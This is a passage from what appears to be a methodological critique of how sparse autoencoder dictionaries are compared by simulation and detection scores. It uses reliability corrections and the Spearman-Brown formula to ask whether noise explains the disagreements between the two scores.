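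The paper describes all the differences for Apertus as small, but its averages imply a larger one. BatchTopK scored 0.70 on detection and Matryoshka 0.62, a $d$ of roughly 0.7, while Matryoshka led on simulation by 0.675 to 0.508. The two scores rank the dictionaries in opposite orders, but the apparent effect of architecture is no larger than the difference between two experiments on one dictionary. In the experiment on generators, the same BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.672 on simulation and 0.62 on detection, almost exactly the same as Matryoshka. Its scores may have differed between the experiments because they included different features.

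Low reliability for single features doesn't by itself prevent a fair comparison of dictionaries, because independent errors largely cancel in an average over 250 features, but shifts shared across features don't cancel. The 0.64 range between draws in Pythia is about four times the 0.15 gap between the Matryoshka and standard dictionaries on simulation. Two dictionaries scored on different draws could therefore rank in either order.

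### Could noise alone make the scores disagree?

Two scores that measured exactly the same quality would still disagree if each contained enough random error. If their reliabilities are $R_1$ and $R_2$ and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

The Pythia values for different draws are 0.12 for simulation after the correction and 0.18 for detection. At these values, the two scores would correlate at only 0.15 even if they measured exactly the same thing. When a study uses so few passages per feature, a low correlation between two scores is therefore almost no evidence that they measure different things.

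The Gemma study, in which simulation and detection correlated at 0.44, was much larger. It used 200 passages per feature for detection, ten times as many as van der Ben and colleagues. The standard formula for a test $k$ times as long is

$$R_k=\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R},$$

which raises their detection reliabilities from 0.18 and 0.07 to 0.68 and 0.43.

The Gemma correlations also limit how unreliable the scores could have been. Simulation correlated at 0.75 with fuzzing, so its reliability must be at least $0.75^2$, or 0.56. Detection correlated at 0.73 with fuzzing, so its reliability must be at least 0.53. The true correlation between simulation and detection is then at most $0.44/(0.75\times0.73)$, or 0.80. Noise could account for much of their disagreement, but not all of it. This limit would be looser if the scores shared some of their errors, which is likely to some extent because they used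 the same explanations and may have used some of the same passages.

Noise is an even weaker explanation for the reversals between generators. Random errors make a difference between two averages harder to detect, but they don't consistently favour one method on inputs and the other on outputs. In Gemma's residual stream, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found gaps in both directions that were larger than the margins of error.
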